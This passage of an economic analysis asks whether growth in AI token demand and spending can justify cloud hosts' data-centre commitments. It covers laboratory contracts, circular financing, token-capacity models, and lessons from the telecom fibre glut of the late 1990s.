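Google looks the least dependent. Anthropic's minimum would make up 21% of Google's backlog if all of it is included there. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog, which was then $625 billion. Oracle's backlog was $523 billion in November 2025, so OpenAI's contract would have been well over half. Amazon's cloud backlog was $244 billion early in 2026, according to CRN, slightly less than the two laboratories alone have since signed for. The Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon totals are out of date, but they show how quickly a few contracts can change a host's backlog.

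Concentrating a backlog among fewer customers makes the revenue from it much less certain, even though the expected value stays the same. Suppose a host has contracts worth $300 billion, and each customer has a 70% chance of being able to pay. The expected revenue is $210 billion however many customers there are. With 100 equal customers whose ability to pay is independent, the host would almost certainly collect between $170 billion and $250 billion. With a single customer, it has a 30% chance of collecting nothing. Two AI laboratories are closer to one customer than to two independent ones, because a loss of confidence in AI would probably make it harder for both to raise money.

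The contracts are large relative to the laboratories' revenue. If OpenAI's contracts were spread evenly over ten years (a period assumed for illustration), they would cost $73 billion a year, nearly one and a half times its annualised revenue in November. Anthropic's would cost $67 billion a year, about equal to its annualised third-quarter revenue. Neither laboratory could comfortably pay this at its present size, but either could if its revenue grew several times over, as Anthropic's had just done.

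Anthropic's contracts bind it more clearly than OpenAI's do. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic can still end any of these three deals if the host seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it, and can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. Another $218 billion is partly cancelable. Sean says Anthropic pays only as each host hands over capacity, so a host whose building is delayed gets paid later. The cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts are not public.

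If a laboratory ran too short of money to pay its host, the host would have a legal claim against it but might prefer to renegotiate.

Outsiders can't easily track this risk from the suppliers' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors points out that every numerical threshold for what a company must disclose about a customer is based on one year or one transaction. A customer that owes a host hundreds of billions of dollars from 2028 on might therefore fall below the threshold in 2026. The newsletter compared the laboratories' largest commitments with each supplier's annual revenue. The commitments were 9.9 times annual revenue for Oracle, 2,057 times for the power developer SB Energy and 3,133 times for the specialist host Nscale. Suppliers with ratios that high still have to finance and build almost everything they have sold.

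Share price movements suggest that investors think the backlogs depend heavily on OpenAI. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's net revenue was well below the $70 billion in earlier reports. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, although neither company had announced anything about OpenAI. The lower figure reflected a different definition of revenue rather than a loss of customers, so investors had either misunderstood the earlier figure or were already nervous about OpenAI's ability to pay.

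### What the buyers have promised to pay

Fortune's November report on Anthropic's filing put the company's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Other totals are much lower because they include different obligations.

| Total for Anthropic | What it counts |
|---|---|
| about $895 billion | All disclosed future spending commitments |
| $671.5 billion | Signed computing contracts, including upper limits (AIStockWire, November) |
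| $517 billion | Computing deals known in September (The Information, relayed by Parekh) |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft (Sean) |

The smallest figure is the safest estimate of what the three largest cloud providers can count on, while the largest better indicates how much revenue Anthropic expects to need.

The hosts have made spending commitments too. According to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed $1.3 trillion to leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion to other orders, including equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's exceed $800 billion. A similar count in July, which excluded Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion.

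The total mixes AI spending with other commitments, such as Meta's consumer hardware and the rights to films and other content that Alphabet and Amazon have agreed to buy. 凤凰网 notes that the total excludes existing leases and debt, and that the figures for Microsoft's purchases date from June. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a separate Morgan Stanley analysis of seven companies, including Nvidia. The bank also counted about $3 trillion in commitments to AI-related infrastructure that don't yet appear on the companies' balance sheets, and another $770 billion of debt and leases that do.

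Commitments cost more to reverse than budgets, so they are stronger evidence of what the hosts believe. They also last much longer than most customers' contracts. Nearly half of Meta's total is for data centre leases that have not begun, and some run for 30 years, while the contracts in Microsoft's backlog have an average of 2.3 years left. A host that leases a building for 30 years to serve a three-year contract would need nine more contracts of the same length to cover the lease.

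Adding these totals together would count some of the same demand more than once. Anthropic's commitment of at least $110 billion to Amazon appears among Anthropic's obligations and in Amazon's backlog. Amazon then orders chips, power and buildings to serve the contract, and those orders appear among its own commitments and in its suppliers' backlogs. Several large figures can therefore depend on one expectation about how much Anthropic's users will pay, and all of them are too high if users pay less than expected.

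Oracle's plans show how risk can move between these companies. It was the first of the five to have negative free cash flow, which it expects to turn positive again in 2028. According to 凤凰网, it wants to limit what it pays up front by using supplier credit and advance payments from customers. These have different implications for demand, because a customer that pays in advance commits its own cash based on its forecast, while a supplier that extends credit takes on some of Oracle's risk to make the sale.

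### Circular financing

A supplier can also invest in its customer, which then uses the money to buy from the supplier. This is known as circular financing. One example in Alphabet's backlog is a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

1. Google and the other partners put resources into Crux AI, and Google receives its minority stake.
2. Crux AI signs the contract with Google, which adds $16.8 billion to its backlog, about 3% of the total.
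3. As Google delivers what Crux AI has ordered, the amount moves from backlog to revenue.

If Google controlled Crux AI, accounting rules would exclude the sale from Google's reported revenue, because a company can't earn revenue from itself. With a minority stake, Google can report the revenue much as it would from any other customer. If Google had supplied 30% of the money Crux AI spends on the contract, about $5 billion of the $16.8 billion would be Google's own money coming back. Unless Crux AI already had paying customers, the other $11.8 billion would come from partners and lenders who expect future users.

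Whether such a deal overstates demand depends on those customers. For example, a host might invest $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends the money on a year of the host's computing. That computing costs the host $7 billion to provide.

| | Laboratory with few users | Laboratory with many users |
|---|---|---|
| Host's investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Host's reported revenue, year one | $10 billion | $10 billion |
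| Host's reported profit, year one | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Host's net cash, year one | −$7 billion | −$7 billion |
| What users pay the laboratory | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Computing it can buy in year two without new investors | at most $2 billion | at most $12 billion |

The host's first-year accounts are the same in both columns. In the left column, $8 billion of the revenue disappears as soon as investors stop paying. In the right column, the customer has real users, and the investment only helped it buy computing time before they paid, much as a bank loan would have. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing what a customer pays for computing with what its own users pay it.

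That comparison is fairly encouraging for Anthropic. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic would spend about $3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026, against revenue of $4.7 billion, and about $6 billion in the second, against revenue of over $11.5 billion. The revenue includes the share kept by cloud partners, and Anthropic has other costs, but its users were paying more than enough to cover its computing costs. Amazon's and Google's revenue from Anthropic in that period did not depend on their investments in the way the left column describes.

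OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is about the same as its annualised revenue late in the year, so it would leave nothing from that revenue for staff or other costs. Its users pay for a great deal of computing, but investors' money funds some of its purchases. An article on TweakTown says the hosts' success also depends on both laboratories continuing to raise funds.

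The hosts can supply little of that money. Zitron counted $77 billion that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had invested in the two laboratories, whose contracts with those companies total at least $664 billion. Even if the laboratories had spent all of that investment on computing from the three companies, it would cover less than 12% of the contracts. Circular financing in this narrow sense is therefore too small to explain the backlogs. Most of the money has to come from users or other investors, and the bigger risk is that they won't provide enough.

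Suppliers can also support demand without investing any cash. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion in guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment, according to Rijo. If the tenant of a guaranteed building stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead. With that guarantee, a lender will finance a building for a tenant it would otherwise have refused, and the resulting lease looks like ordinary demand. Such support is easy to overlook when adding up investments because Alphabet spends nothing unless something goes wrong.

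Defenders of the build-out argue that investing in customers is a normal way to develop a new market. They can also point to Jassy's precedent, Amazon's cloud business, which now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. That business shows that early losses can pay off, but it is one success chosen with hindsight, and Amazon's first data centres cost a small fraction of today's spending. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the current spending may never pay off, according to Stanciuc.

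Nvidia sells chips to AI laboratories and specialist hosts, and has also invested heavily in them. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure Spending Frenzy?* argues that its withdrawal from such deals could force hosts and AI developers to defer or cut their spending. The withdrawal may soon show how much of the demand for Nvidia's chips depended on its funding. If orders from the companies it funded fall soon after the funding does, Nvidia was paying for part of the demand it reported, but if they keep buying as many chips with money from their own users, they didn't need its investments.

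## Models that compare token growth with computing capacity

Budgets and backlogs show how much computing capacity companies expect to need, while two studies from 2026 tried to calculate whether token use is growing fast enough to fill the data centres being built. In May, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce and concluded that demand would probably outgrow that supply. In July, Matsuoka calculated how fast token use must grow for new data centres to be profitable, and put the chance of a crash at 25%.

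### How many tokens the chips could produce

A token from a large model takes much more computation than one from a small model, so Epoch AI assumed that every chip runs the same one, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The chips are 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell design, in racks of 72. At the end of 2025 they supplied about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

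A request has two stages, and a different part of the hardware limits each:

1. **Reading the input.** The rack processes all the input tokens at once, so computing speed is the limit. An input of 8,000 tokens takes about one millisecond of the rack's time.
2. **Writing the output.** The rack produces one token at a time, and for each one it has to read the model's parameters and the stored context from memory. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data in and out of memory, is therefore the limit.

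A rack can serve many users with a single reading of the parameters. It can also process the next group's input while it waits for memory. The slower of the two resources then sets the pace. For *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000,

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5*B* (computing) and 869 + 0.5*B* (memory)

| Users served at once | Computing time | Memory time | Output tokens per second |
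|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | about 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | about 667,000 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 ms | 1,738 ms | about 667,000 |

Each additional user makes the rack more productive, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, computing speed is the limit, and adding users only slows answers for everyone.

Real racks fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark. K2.5 appears to share K2.6's design. The predictions fit the results best when Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 65% of their stated computing speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, with a delay of five milliseconds per token. This reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. The largest tests used much smaller systems than a 72-chip rack, so the estimate for a full rack is an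 extrapolation.

Together, the racks could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion for those with 25,000, and 500 million for those with 128,000. The longer requests are typical of coding agents. Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year.

### Whether demand exceeds that capacity

Existing traffic would use a small share of the available computing capacity. Epoch AI cites an Exponential View estimate that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. If that total includes input tokens, as Google's very likely does, and there are eight input tokens for each output token, then about 560 million a second are output, which is less than 3% of the capacity for short requests.

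Cloud hosts nevertheless reported shortages, partly because many chips are not used to serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the largest developers' computing between research, training and inference, and only inference serves users. Many models also cost more to run than Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi at close to cost and that OpenAI keeps half the price of its GPT models as margin. If so, GPT-5.5, which sells for 7.5 times as much as Kimi, would cost nearly four times as much to run, and the same chips would produce about a quarter as many tokens. The capacity figures are therefore an upper limit on the number of tokens available to users.

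To estimate potential demand, Epoch AI started from about 30 million software engineers worldwide, 47% of whom use AI daily. It assumed that these daily users consumed tokens as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees averaged about a million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. Potential demand would therefore be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

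Capacity of 500 million to 20 billion overlaps with demand of 200 million to 4 billion, so the ranges alone cannot show whether there is a shortage. They also rest on different request lengths. Epoch AI converted Meta's and Apple's use into output tokens by assuming 25,000 input tokens per request, but it found a possible shortage by comparing the result with capacity for 128,000-token requests. Output makes up a smaller share of a company's tokens when requests are longer. The next table uses the same request length for supply and demand and keeps Epoch AI's other assumptions, including the Kimi prices that its Apple figure implies.

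| Input tokens per request | Capacity (billion output tokens a second) | Demand at Meta's rate | Demand at Apple's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.43 | 7.5 |
| 25,000 | 6 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

Demand exceeds capacity in only one of the six comparisons, where every engineer spends Apple's full allowance on very long requests. That would cost about $4.2 billion a day, or $1.5 trillion a year, more than seven times Gerstner's estimate of the laboratories' 2026 revenue. Apple's allowance is also a spending limit rather than a record of use.

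Meta's figure measures actual use, but it dates from the month of the Claudeonomics leaderboard, when staff had a reason to waste tokens. Because it is an average over all employees, including those who don't write software, Meta's engineers may have used more. Engineers at most other companies probably use less.

Epoch AI's case for a coming shortage rests more on growth. It put demand growth at roughly tenfold a year, based on the totals from Google and Exponential View. The time until demand catches up with capacity is

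years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ capacity growth)

For requests with 25,000 input tokens, demand would catch up with computing capacity in about four months if engineers spend Apple's limit, and in nearly three and a half years if they use tokens at Meta's rate. Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If demand grew at that slower pace from Meta's rate, it would take more than a decade to catch up. If underlying demand only doubles or triples each year, as Matsuoka believes, it will never catch up.

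Token totals can also grow because people switch to smaller models, which need less hardware per token. In the last full week of November, Chinese models processed 166 trillion tokens and American models 14 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). Much of the Chinese volume came from cheap models such as Tencent's Hy4 Flash. EconoTimes reports that Hy4 Flash uses 12 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for Kimi. Epoch AI acknowledged that it didn't know how large the models behind the growth were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the article as an informal analysis that gives its two writers' views, not the organisation's.

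### Matsuoka's solvency threshold

Matsuoka measures a data centre's capacity by how much data its chips can read from memory, because that limits how fast they write output. Better software reduces the memory traffic per token, for example by compressing the stored context, so demand for chips grows more slowly than token use:

growth in demand for chips = token growth × (1 − yearly fall in memory traffic per token)

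If token use doubles and memory traffic per token falls by 30%, demand for chips grows by 40% (2 × 0.7 = 1.4).

Matsuoka expects capacity to grow by 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, or about 2.64-fold in total. He treats the build-out as solvent if chips are at least 90% busy in 2029. If chips are fully used in 2026, demand for them must grow 2.38-fold over the three years (0.9 × 2.64), or about 1.33-fold a year, to reach that level. Dividing by 0.7 gives the required growth in tokens, about 1.9-fold a year. If token use grew only 1.5-fold a year, chips would be about 45% busy by 2029.

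| Yearly fall in memory traffic per token | Token growth needed per year |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6-fold |
| 30% | 1.9-fold |
| 45% | 2.4-fold |

Matsuoka rounds the middle figure to twofold and says growth must continue at that rate for four years, but the calculation covers only three yearly increases. Adding 2030, when he expects capacity to grow by another 15%, lowers the threshold slightly, to 1.8-fold.

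Slower progress in software would make it easier for hosts to fill their chips, because each token would need more hardware. Matsuoka considers this the strongest argument against a crash. Compression of stored context is already close to its theoretical limit, so one of the largest sources of hardware savings may soon run out.

The arithmetic is sound, but several of the inputs are judgements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
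|---|---|---|
| Growth in capacity, 2026–2029 | 2.6-fold | His reading of announced spending plans |
| Yearly fall in memory traffic per token | 30%, tested from 15% to 45% | Judgement, informed by price and efficiency trends |
| Use of chips in 2026 | Full | Assumption, consistent with reported shortages |
| Use of chips needed in 2029 | 90% | Chosen cut-off |
| Probability of a crash | 25% | Judgement |

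Matsuoka's capacity figure is the most doubtful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, which is as much growth as Matsuoka expects over three years. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, token use would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year to keep the chips 90% busy. Capacity probably won't grow that fast for three more years, because chip budgets would have to keep rising steeply. Even so, Matsuoka's figure for capacity growth looks low. It is close to the growth in Microsoft's plan to double its capacity in two years, but hosts often measure capacity in electrical power, which doesn't count gains in chip efficiency. Matsuoka estimates that Nvidia's next generation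 of chips, Rubin, delivers 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth per watt as the H100. The true threshold for token growth is therefore probably higher than twofold.

### The five scenarios

Matsuoka combines the threshold with assumptions about prices and politics to describe five possible outcomes for 2026 to 2030.

| Outcome | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance by owners of older chips | 25% | Token growth stays near the threshold, and companies whose chips are already paid for set prices |
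| Commoditisation crash | 25% | Token growth drops below 1.7-fold a year, or prices of premium models fall toward those of cheap ones |
| Growth fills the new capacity | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5-fold a year |
| Profits move to the software around models | 18% | Premium prices hold, while models become interchangeable |
| Geopolitical split | 12% | Export controls divide the market |

Matsuoka's 25% crash probability is best read as one informed researcher's opinion, not as a result that follows from the threshold. Over five rounds of revision, he raised it from 15% to 30%, then reduced it to 25% because a few weeks of evidence about corporate budgets seemed too little to justify the higher figure. He discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped build the models and that OpenAI's ChatGPT commented on the probabilities.

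### Goldman Sachs' forecast

Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts that token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. That is about 2.2-fold a year, only slightly above Matsuoka's threshold. The bank's analysts simulated tasks such as booking travel and answering customer service calls, counted the tokens the agents used, and estimated how widely people would adopt agents. They expect 12% of knowledge workers to use agents in 2030.

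Goldman's forecast implies a starting point of 5 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, while Exponential View's estimate is equivalent to more than 13 quadrillion. If that estimate is correct, token use would need to grow only ninefold, or about 1.7-fold a year, to reach Goldman's total for 2030, which is below the threshold. The two estimates may not count the same things, but the comparison shows that a forecast total can be enormous and still imply too little growth to fill the planned data centres.

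Goldman also reports that the hardware cost of a token is falling by 60% to 70% a year. If this continued while token use grew 2.2-fold a year, the total cost of serving those tokens would fall by 11% to 34% a year. Cloud hosts would then need to spend less on inference each year, unless token use grew at least 2.5-fold a year. Falling costs may still improve hosts' profit margins, as Goldman suggests. The bank does not forecast that costs will keep falling so quickly until 2030. It expects chips to be scarce for at least another year and thinks supply could catch up with demand in two.

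### Did demand change in the second quarter?

Matsuoka argued that businesses began to ration tokens in the second quarter of 2026. If he is right, forecasts based on earlier experience, such as Goldman's, are too optimistic. In July he called this shift unconfirmed, but later data allow a first check.

Token volumes have since kept rising. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts OpenRouter's total at 790 trillion tokens in October, 37% more than in September and nearly 25 times as many as in January. Google's API traffic also grew by about 40% in the third quarter. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8% to 76% in a year, which helps explain why any savings on each task did not slow the growth in total volume.

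Spending did slow, but later than he suggested. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to a Silicon Data index. OpenRouter's price elasticity measure is a poor guide to buyers' price sensitivity, but it helps date the slowdown because a value near one means spending is barely growing. EconoTimes reports values of 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth.

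Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes spending on OpenRouter as flat and the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero". An elasticity near zero would mean that lower prices had almost no effect on use, but the measure was approaching one, and token volume had risen 39% in four weeks. Kedrosky is right that OpenRouter is only part of the market, but he considers it a useful guide because its users want the most advanced models. Their recent shift to cheap models makes this reasoning less convincing.

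Ramp's records show a similar gap between volume and spending. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token volume among Ramp's customers grew 85-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, while spending grew 29-fold. Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were also slowing their spending the most, and that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of the work. This suggests that these companies were paying less per token rather than giving up on AI.

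Tunguz points out that corporate card data misses direct contracts and sales through cloud marketplaces, which supply nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. He cites Anthropic's 13.6-fold revenue growth in the first half of 2026 as evidence that cheaper AI can still bring in more money. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but even the slower pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

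### Why tokens can pass the test while dollars fail it

A data centre's owner pays for chips with money, not tokens, and Matsuoka himself argues that the threshold should be in dollars. If new capacity costs as much per unit as old capacity, revenue has to grow as fast as capacity to cover the cost. Capacity growth of 2.6-fold in three years is about 38% a year, so

token growth needed = 1.38 ÷ (1 − yearly fall in average price)

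| Yearly fall in average token price | Token growth needed per year |
|---|---|
| 17% | 1.7-fold |
| 30% | 2.0-fold |
| 60% | 3.5-fold |
| 83% | 8.1-fold |

When prices and memory traffic per token both fall by 30% a year, the answer is almost the same as Matsuoka's threshold. His calculation therefore tests solvency only if prices fall no faster than the hardware needed per token. If prices fall faster, chips can be fully used while revenue is too low.

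For example, token use might triple in a year while memory traffic per token falls by 30% and the average price per token falls by 60%. Demand for chips would then be 2.1 times its earlier level, so a host that had expanded its capacity by 38% would report a severe shortage. But customers' total spending on tokens would rise by only 20%, and revenue per unit of capacity would fall by 13%. Rents could stay high for a while because laboratories would still compete for chips, but they would have less revenue per unit of capacity to pay those rents.

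Growth on OpenRouter was more than fast enough over most of 2026. The average price fell by 83% between early January and mid-November, but paid token use rose 44-fold, far above the eightfold increase in the table. Data for the latest months are mixed. The required growth of 38% a year is about 2.7% a month. The 8% rise in spending that EconoTimes reported for November exceeds that rate. The flat spending in the four weeks to mid-November and the 1.65% increase in Ramp's October data fall short of it. A few weeks of data from two platforms cannot establish a trend, but if spending across the whole market kept growing that slowly, the planned capacity would not pay for itself.

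The result also depends on what share of tokens sells at premium prices. Matsuoka estimates that 10% to 20% can, then calculates the share each year's chips would need to break even. Chips bought in 2027 need only 8% to 11% in every case he considers. Chips bought in 2026 at high memory prices need 31% even if premium prices hold. Chips bought in 2028 and 2029 need 10% to 17% if premium prices hold, but 21% to 38% if premium prices fall along with those of cheap models and memory stays expensive.

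Companies were already committing money to the 2028 and 2029 data centres when he wrote, so the returns on them depend heavily on whether the best models stay expensive. He suggests treating a price cut of more than 30% on a leading model as a warning. The average price of Anthropic's tokens fell by about half between late August and late November 2026, but that average also reflects caching and the mix of models. The list prices of its most capable models would be a better test.

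## What happened after earlier infrastructure shortages

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies justified laying fibre-optic cable much as cloud hosts now justify building data centres. Internet traffic was growing fast, networks were congested, and they expected demand to exceed supply for years. Traffic kept growing, but many of the companies went bankrupt.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

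The US Commerce Department helped spread the best-known growth figure of the period, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Its 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, credited the estimate to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the phone company WorldCom. The report also gave the figure elsewhere as fact, and TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) traced that version to a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power.

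Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold a year. In October 1998, *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, by two researchers at AT&T's laboratories, put growth at only about 100% a year (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998). *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) later estimated traffic on US backbones, the internet's main long-distance links. The next table compares those estimates with what doubling every 100 days from December 1996 would have implied.

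| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The 1994 figure is precise because the backbone was then a publicly funded network with good records. Most commercial carriers kept their traffic data secret, so the later figures are rough. But even the highest estimate for 2000 is about a thousandth of what the claim implied.

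The claim had once been nearly true. Internet traffic grew about 90-fold in the two years to December 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate access brought the public online. People then extrapolated from those two years. Matsuoka suspects the same mistake in forecasts based on the rapid spread of AI agents.

UUNET also routinely counted the capacity of its fibre as traffic, according to Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. WorldCom replied that the figure had always described capacity, which it was expanding quickly to fill orders from internet service providers. The providers ordered what they expected to need, so the figure was partly a forecast.

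Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so from the end of 1994, each of the world's 500 million users would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000, although most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000.

Many experts knew the claim was false. Experienced engineers at large networks told Odlyzko in 2010 that they had stopped believing it by the late 1990s but had not said so publicly. Some had found that it helped them get money for equipment. When Odlyzko told managers at AT&T's internet business in 2000 that internet traffic was only doubling each year, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining market share, but the managers could argue for a bigger budget more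 easily if they appeared to be falling behind.

The shortage was real for a time. Odlyzko's correspondents said growth slowed in 1997 partly because manufacturers and local phone companies couldn't supply equipment and connections fast enough. It was therefore reasonable to think there was a lot of demand for new capacity.

Coffman and Odlyzko tested this idea with records from JANET, Britain's academic network, which doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link in May 1998. JANET announced that afternoon use had quickly passed 80 of the new 90 megabits a second, and called this evidence of suppressed demand. But in the daily records, traffic had risen by less than a third, and average weekday utilisation had fallen from about 58% to about 34%. Cloud hosts could publish the same before-and-after comparison whenever they open a data centre.

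### Why growing traffic did not save the builders

Fibre capacity grew far faster than traffic. Odlyzko estimated that long-distance fibre mileage in the US grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The Economist, quoted by TaoSecurity, reported that better equipment had also let each strand carry 100 times as much, so total capacity rose 500-fold while demand only quadrupled. That demand figure is lower than Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate for internet traffic, probably because it includes phone traffic, which grew slowly.

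If traffic had doubled every 100 days for those four years, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, and 500 times the capacity would have been far too little. But traffic doubled yearly, which required only 16 times the capacity. Most of the excess came from better equipment, so there would have been plenty of capacity even if nobody had laid more cable.

Estimates of how much fibre was in use were very low. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the share at 5% in June 2001, and Dreazen later gave 2.7%. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports an estimate that only a tenth of fibres carried traffic and those fibres used a tenth of their channels. These figures exaggerate the waste, because carriers lay spare strands to avoid digging again. Customers also choose to pay for spare capacity. Odlyzko found that traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to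 the United States grew 88% a year from 1996 to 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year because users wanted faster responses and prices were falling.

Prices are better evidence of the glut. According to the Richmond Fed, a fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. At those prices, a carrier whose traffic doubled every year would have lost about a third of its revenue every year:

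2 × (590,000 ÷ 1,800,000) = 0.66

Most of the long-distance data carriers went bankrupt, according to Dreazen. Forecasting demand correctly wasn't enough to prevent failure. Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, correctly assumed in its original plan that traffic would double each year. But it also assumed that competitors would struggle to get cable, ships and permits, and many competitors, attracted by a higher figure for traffic growth, got them.

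Users got cheap bandwidth, and some later investors bought networks at low prices. Level 3, a fibre company whose chief executive had cited the faster growth rate to investors, lost more than 95% of its stock market value. It survived and used part of a $500 million investment from a group led by Warren Buffett to buy weaker rivals. Dreazen expected bankrupt carriers to shed their debts, return to business and undercut everyone else.

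Traffic volume was also a poor guide to which networks would earn the most. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that US mobile phone calls produced about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, less than a tenth of internet traffic. Yet mobile companies earned more than $49 billion that year, while internet connections brought in less than $25 billion. A terabyte of phone calls therefore brought in at least 25 times as much revenue as a terabyte of internet traffic.

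### Loans to customers and orders that disappeared

Odlyzko notes that telecoms equipment makers' sales crashed while total revenue from telecoms services was still rising. Equipment makers' sales depend on how fast their customers are expanding, so they can collapse even when the customers' growth only slows.

Lucent, a large equipment maker, kept its sales growing by lending customers the money to buy. According to Treasury & Risk (2002), its sales staff ignored warnings about customers' credit because Wall Street expected double-digit growth. Lucent extended $8.1 billion in credit, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. Hundreds of internet and phone companies then went bankrupt, and Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer financing in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. The circular deals of 2026 rely more on buying shares in customers than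 on lending to them, but a supplier loses money either way if the customer fails.

Cisco, which makes the routers that direct internet traffic, reported the clearest case of orders disappearing. Components were scarce in 2000, so it stockpiled them and committed to buying more. Its finance chief said demand had "consistently exceeded our expectations throughout most of calendar year 2000". On 16 April 2001, Cisco (2001) warned that revenue would fall by about 30% in a single quarter. It still expected its market to grow by 30% to 50% a year in the long term.

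Cisco wrote down $2.25 billion of excess inventory and purchase commitments that quarter. Its annual report still shows sales up 18% for the year to July 2001, because growth in the first half outweighed the collapse in the second. A turning point for AI companies could be just as hard to see in yearly growth rates.

MHL News' *Market Trends* reports that Cisco's backlog disappeared as customers cancelled duplicate orders and new orders didn't come in. It also describes a model by Erica Plambeck and Mor Armony in which a manufacturer that can't tell duplicate orders from real ones may build too much capacity or too little. Plambeck said Intel and other chip makers ignored their order bookings for this reason.

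### Graphics cards and memory chips

Demand can be short-lived even when customers pay full price and use everything they buy. During 2017 the price of Ether, a cryptocurrency, rose from under $10 to nearly $800. People bought Nvidia's graphics cards to mine it, which means running calculations that earn new coins. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 52% year over year in its second fiscal quarter and 25% in its third.

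The US securities regulator's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (SEC, 2022) found that Nvidia had information showing that mining was a significant factor in this growth, but left this out of two quarterly reports. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

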